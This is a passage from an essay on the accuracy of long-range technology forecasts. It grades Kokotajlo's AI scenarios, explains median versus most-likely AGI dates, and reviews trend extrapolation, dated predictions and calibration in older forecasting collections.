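More recent AI narratives are detailed enough to check claim by claim. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* at a weekend workshop in 2021. The table shows some of the claims Nardo picks out and the results Nardo reports.

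| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then act as agents | Happened |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Happened |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| AI propaganda surges | Happened, but less than he feared |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions | Did not happen |
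| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Kokotajlo says he was probably wrong |

The correct predictions are impressive for 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo drew on Kokotajlo's own review and an independent one, but chose which claims to list, so the table is not a fair sample of the claims in the story. Kokotajlo also wrote the story as a single course of events without a probability for each claim, so readers can't tell whether he thought the ideological split was 90% likely or merely the most interesting possibility.

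*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, repeats the pattern. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track. Its scenario also has China merging its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about when its writers expected AGI. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for its arrival, but their median dates were later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, had a median of 2028 when *AI 2027* came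 out, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030.

A scenario like this is better graded by comparing its pace with actual progress than by counting its correct claims. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which implies that an event placed two years after publication should arrive after about two years and eight months. That prediction would be marked wrong in a simple count. Grading by pace works only for things that move along a scale, not for events such as China merging its laboratories.

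### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Forecasts about information technology did best in three of the collections. Kott and Perconti's scientists gave an average score of 0.87 to forecasts about sensing, communications and cyberwarfare, and 0.65 to those about weapons, armour and vehicles. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, but less than half of those in other fields were. New Space Economy reports the same advantage for computers and robotics in the Defense Department project. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to follow, because computing power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967.

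Extending a trend into the future works only if the trend is real. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. Luu points out that the American figure was about 0.2 years, and that growth was steady or slowing. Kurzweil also expected computing to speed up ever faster, when chip engineers already knew that an important source of the gains was about to run out. In both cases he extended a curve without checking what was driving it. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, by contrast, a rule that simply extended measured trends was hard to beat.

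Accuracy also tends to fall as a forecast needs more steps to come true. All three science fiction writers did better on what technology could do than on how it would change the economy or culture. New Space Economy recommends separating five claims that people often treat as one: that a technology is technically possible, that it has been demonstrated, that it is in operation, that customers have widely adopted it, and that it has had a large economic effect. Kott and Perconti's high score covers only the early steps. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would come, but his forecasts of their political effects also depended on how voters, governments and companies would react.

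In the Defense Department project, the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually, but numerical methods were better at predicting when. An organiser can therefore ask experts how likely an event is ever to happen, and then ask for the dates by which, assuming it does, there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it will have happened. If there is a trend, she can compare the dates with it.

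Dates make a forecast easier to grade, but there is little evidence that they make it more accurate. In Arb's collection, 11 of the difficult, purely technological predictions with definite dates were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous, which is too small a sample to show a difference from undated predictions. Forecasters who commit to dates may also know their subjects better, so adding dates to someone else's vague predictions might not improve them. The same caution applies to every feature of the forecasts in these collections, because nobody assigned forecasters at random to subjects or methods.

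### Probabilities beyond ten years

Kahn and Wiener came closest to stating their confidence in a large set of technology forecasts when they called their 100 innovations "very likely". Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser takes this to mean 90% to 95%. If they meant 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Assigning 50% to every innovation would have earned a better score, 0.25. Kahn and Wiener could still have been good at choosing which innovations to list, but in that case readers who took "very likely" to mean 90% would have expected twice as many as arrived.

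Tetlock and colleagues measured calibration and found that, on nuclear weapons, the typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency was about five percentage points for both specialists and others. But this figure combines forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years, and forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points, so someone who believed 4% had to say zero. Across both subjects, 65% of answers were zero. The result is weak evidence about whether events rated at 20% or 60% happen that often, and it doesn't cover technology.

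Nobody has measured how well calibrated probability forecasts about technology are at horizons beyond ten years. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* explains why progress is slow. Someone who makes hundreds of ten-year forecasts today must wait ten years to learn from them, and another ten to find out whether she learned the right lesson. Many of her errors will also share a cause, such as unexpectedly fast economic growth.

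RAND's 1964 science panel may offer a quicker way to test long-range forecasts, because its members gave much more detailed probabilities than Gordon and Helmer published. If the original questionnaires survive, researchers could score those probabilities against more than sixty years of history, though they would first have to agree on what "general immunisation" meant.
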